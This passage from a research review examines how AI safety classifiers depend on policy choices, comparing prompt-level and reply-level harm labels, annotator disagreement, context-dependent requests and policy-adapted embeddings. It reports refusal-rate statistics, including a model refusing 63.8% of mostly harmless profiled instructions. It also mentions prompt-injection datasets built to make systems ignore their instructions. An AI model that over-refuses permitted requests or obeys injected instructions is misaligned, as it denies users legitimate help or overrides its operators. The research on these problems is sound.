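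Piao and colleagues tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict was correct under the policy in its prompt. This mostly avoided the drop in score that ordinary training causes. Averaged over the five levels, the untrained model scored 48.7. Ordinary training on an existing image-safety dataset lowered the score to 32.8, while reinforcement learning on the same data gave 45.6. Training on edited pairs brought the score to 49.4, which is too close to 48.7 to count as an improvement on so few images.

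### Harmful requests and harmful replies

Even under a fixed policy, a developer has to decide what a classifier should predict, such as whether the request breaks the policy or whether the main model's reply will be harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* compares these two targets on 41,944 prompt-reply pairs from seven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

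Only 1,535 of the replies, or 3.7%, went along with a malicious purpose. Even if all 1,535 were replies to prompts labelled malicious, at least 93% of the replies to such prompts were safe. The prompt's label matched the reply's label on 50.5% of pairs, and agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of 0.06).

The meaning of "malicious" explains part of this gap. Of the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious, 2,658 come from collections of prompt injections, which try to make a system ignore its instructions. The other 520 come from AdvBench, whose prompts ask directly for something harmful. The 93% therefore reflects results on injections more than on requests for dangerous help.

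The study also fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts together with replies, then tested them with and without the replies. The area under the precision-recall curve for Llama Guard 3 was 0.885 with the reply and 0.052 without it, compared with about 0.036 for random guessing. The other four scored 0.65 to 0.71 with the reply and 0.38 to 0.51 without it. A classifier trained on prompts alone might do better, but the study did not train one.

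A prompt-only classifier cannot predict every reply, however much it is trained, because different models reply differently to the same prompt. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. If a developer labels groups of requests by how the main model replies to them, replacing that model changes the labels just as a new policy would. For 491 of the 509 prompts, at least two of the seven models would produce opposite labels.

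Request classifiers are still useful despite these results, because flagging a request that breaks the policy is correct even when the main model would have refused it. But labelling requests is the wrong target for a developer who mainly wants to prevent harmful replies. That developer could instead check the reply as the model writes it. Given about a third of the reply, the classifiers reached 85–95% of their score on the full reply.

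### People who apply one policy differently

Raters also confuse the two targets. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* fits simple rules to each person's labels in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. The task was to judge the model's replies, but some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy did not clearly cover. The study distinguishes both problems from disagreements over values. Better instructions can fix the first problem and clearer policy wording the second, but neither removes differences in values.

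*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement about requests themselves. In the study, 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts, mostly borderline ones, from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of middling to high harmfulness, such as a question about which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm.

Some of this disagreement is predictable. The team gave GPT-4.1 a set of 100 rated prompts and had it predict individual people's ratings of the other 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.263 with no examples, 0.254 when the examples showed everyone's average ratings, and 0.196 when they showed the person's own. The person's own ratings therefore cut the error by about a quarter, while the average ratings hardly reduced it.

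Random disagreement about the same text does not break Rigollet's cluster assumption. Stable disagreement has a different effect, because each person applies a slightly different policy to the same graph, and each policy has its own α. If a group has only a few labels, they may also reflect the wrong policy. If 60% of people would call a group harmful, one person's label matches the majority view 60% of the time, and a vote of five people matches it only 68% of the time.

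### When the request alone is not enough

Some requests have no single verdict even for one rater applying one policy. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs identical questions with different motives. A notary preparing for a signing and an identity thief can both ask which documents verify someone's identity. The study's annotation guide includes a third label, "ambiguous", for requests that could reasonably have either kind of motive.

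*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,507 instructions that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with a particular medical condition or criminal record. One is a request for the best way to start a fire quickly, which could come from a camper or a convicted arsonist. Given the user's profile with each instruction, 18 models refused an average of 18.6% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%, while three versions of Llama Guard refused between 4% and 6%. Newer models may use such information better. Some of the paper's verdicts are also debatable, such as counting it as unsafe for a shopping agent to buy beer for someone with alcohol use disorder.

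Earlier turns can also change a request's category. "How long does it take to work?" is harmless after a question about yeast but may be harmful after a question about drugging somebody. The two requests have identical text, so a teacher that sees only the latest message gives them a similarity of 1, and a student that copies the teacher's similarities can't separate them.

A developer can embed the profile and the earlier messages along with the request. But a thousand requests combined with the 157 profiles in that study make 157,000 inputs, and two inputs with the same profile may have similar embeddings because of the profile, even if the requests differ. The added context also makes inputs longer, and Ronchetti found that the accuracy of neighbour votes based on activations fell close to chance on long prompts.

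For agents, the relevant facts may be outside the conversation. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), an AI agent receives ordinary workplace requests and has to look through company records. A user might describe two documents as duplicates when they contain different resolutions, or ask the agent to send an update that still needs somebody's approval. A classifier that reads only the request can't detect these problems because the request looks ordinary without the records.

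### Making similarity depend on the policy

A developer can change the similarities to suit a policy, although the argument so far assumes they are fixed. In the earlier four-group example, an instruction to weight shared intent more heavily than shared topic would make intent the main division.

Embedding models that accept instructions can do something like this. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, tested them on customer messages that can be grouped either by what the customer feels or by what they need. A model scores 100 if it ignores the instruction and 200 if it always follows it. Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained with instructions, scored 190. Models without such training treat an instruction as more text to embed. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025), which adapts generic embeddings to each instruction, also describes these models as unable to follow instructions.

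Luo and Chatziafratis also found a way to adapt these models without training them. They give a language model the text followed by a question, and record its attention to each word just before it answers. The embedding model then gives more weight to the words that received more attention. This raised the scores of five embedding models from 100 to between 125 and 158.

In their test on 2,144 news articles, a linear probe could already predict an article's country from the ordinary embeddings with 94–96% accuracy, although the articles did not cluster by country. After the change, the probe's accuracy moved by less than one point, but a score from 0 to 100 for how well the clusters matched the countries rose by 15 to 27 points. Harm is similar if a probe can predict it from embeddings that do not cluster by harm. But for four of the five models, the gain was two to six times larger when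 the article named the country than when it only implied it, and requests often leave a harmful purpose implied. The study did not test harm.

Training on contrastive pairs builds the policy into the classifier. For *Shieldstral*, a language model rewrote safe texts so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one. For each rewritten text, the classifier then learned to answer "yes" to a question about the first rule and "no" to a question about the second. On rules from a separately designed list of 52 narrow categories, the final version reached an F1 of 91.3%. The gpt-oss-safeguard model, which has nearly seven times as many parameters and writes out its reasoning before answering, reached 94.1%. This is good evidence that a small classifier can adapt to a new rule without new labels, though language models wrote the test texts. It is not evidence for the cluster assumption, because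 the classifier learned from labels, and its training did not rely on similar texts having the same label.

A third option is to reshape the graph with a few labels. Suppose a developer uses them to fit a probe that scores harmful requests 1 and harmless ones −1, then adds c times the product of two requests' scores to their similarity. In the four-group example, this raises the intent pattern's sum from 0.4 to 0.4 + 4c and leaves the topic pattern's sum at 1.0, so any c above 0.15 makes intent the main division. But the developer can already classify every request with the probe, so clustering adds nothing.

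### How many labels this takes

The three methods need different numbers of new labels for a new policy, and all rely on earlier training.

| Way of adapting similarity | New labels to apply a policy | What earlier training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed embeddings | At least one per group, if the instruction works | A model that follows instructions |
| Contrastive pairs | None, if a question can express the rule | 54.1 million labelled samples |
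| Reshaping with a probe | About 50 to 100 per class in favourable tests | A language model whose activations reveal harm |

The last row uses Llorente-Saguer's results, and the harder datasets that Wu and Wei built suggest that subtle policies need more labels. A general adjustment of the whole 768-dimensional embedding space has 295,296 free parameters, so a few dozen labels can realistically change only a few directions.

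Checking the result requires more labels. In Lu and colleagues' collection, one change altered a fifth of the labels, so a random sample of 14 posts would have a 95% chance of including an affected one. If a revision affects only one request in a thousand, developers need about 3,000 labels for the same chance, just as they would to find an equally rare harmful request. They can avoid most of this labeling by searching for requests that the revised clause mentions, but such a search can miss unexpected effects of the new wording.

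The cluster assumption is most useful here when the policy-dependent score is easy to obtain but unreliable. Suppose the score is right for 80% of requests and its mistakes are independent. In a group of five requests that all deserve the same verdict, a majority vote of their scores is right 94% of the time. The developer gets this improvement without new labels, but only if the requests in each group deserve the same verdict under the current policy and the mistakes are independent. If the model that produces the scores misapplies a clause of the policy, the mistakes are not independent, and it may get all five requests wrong.
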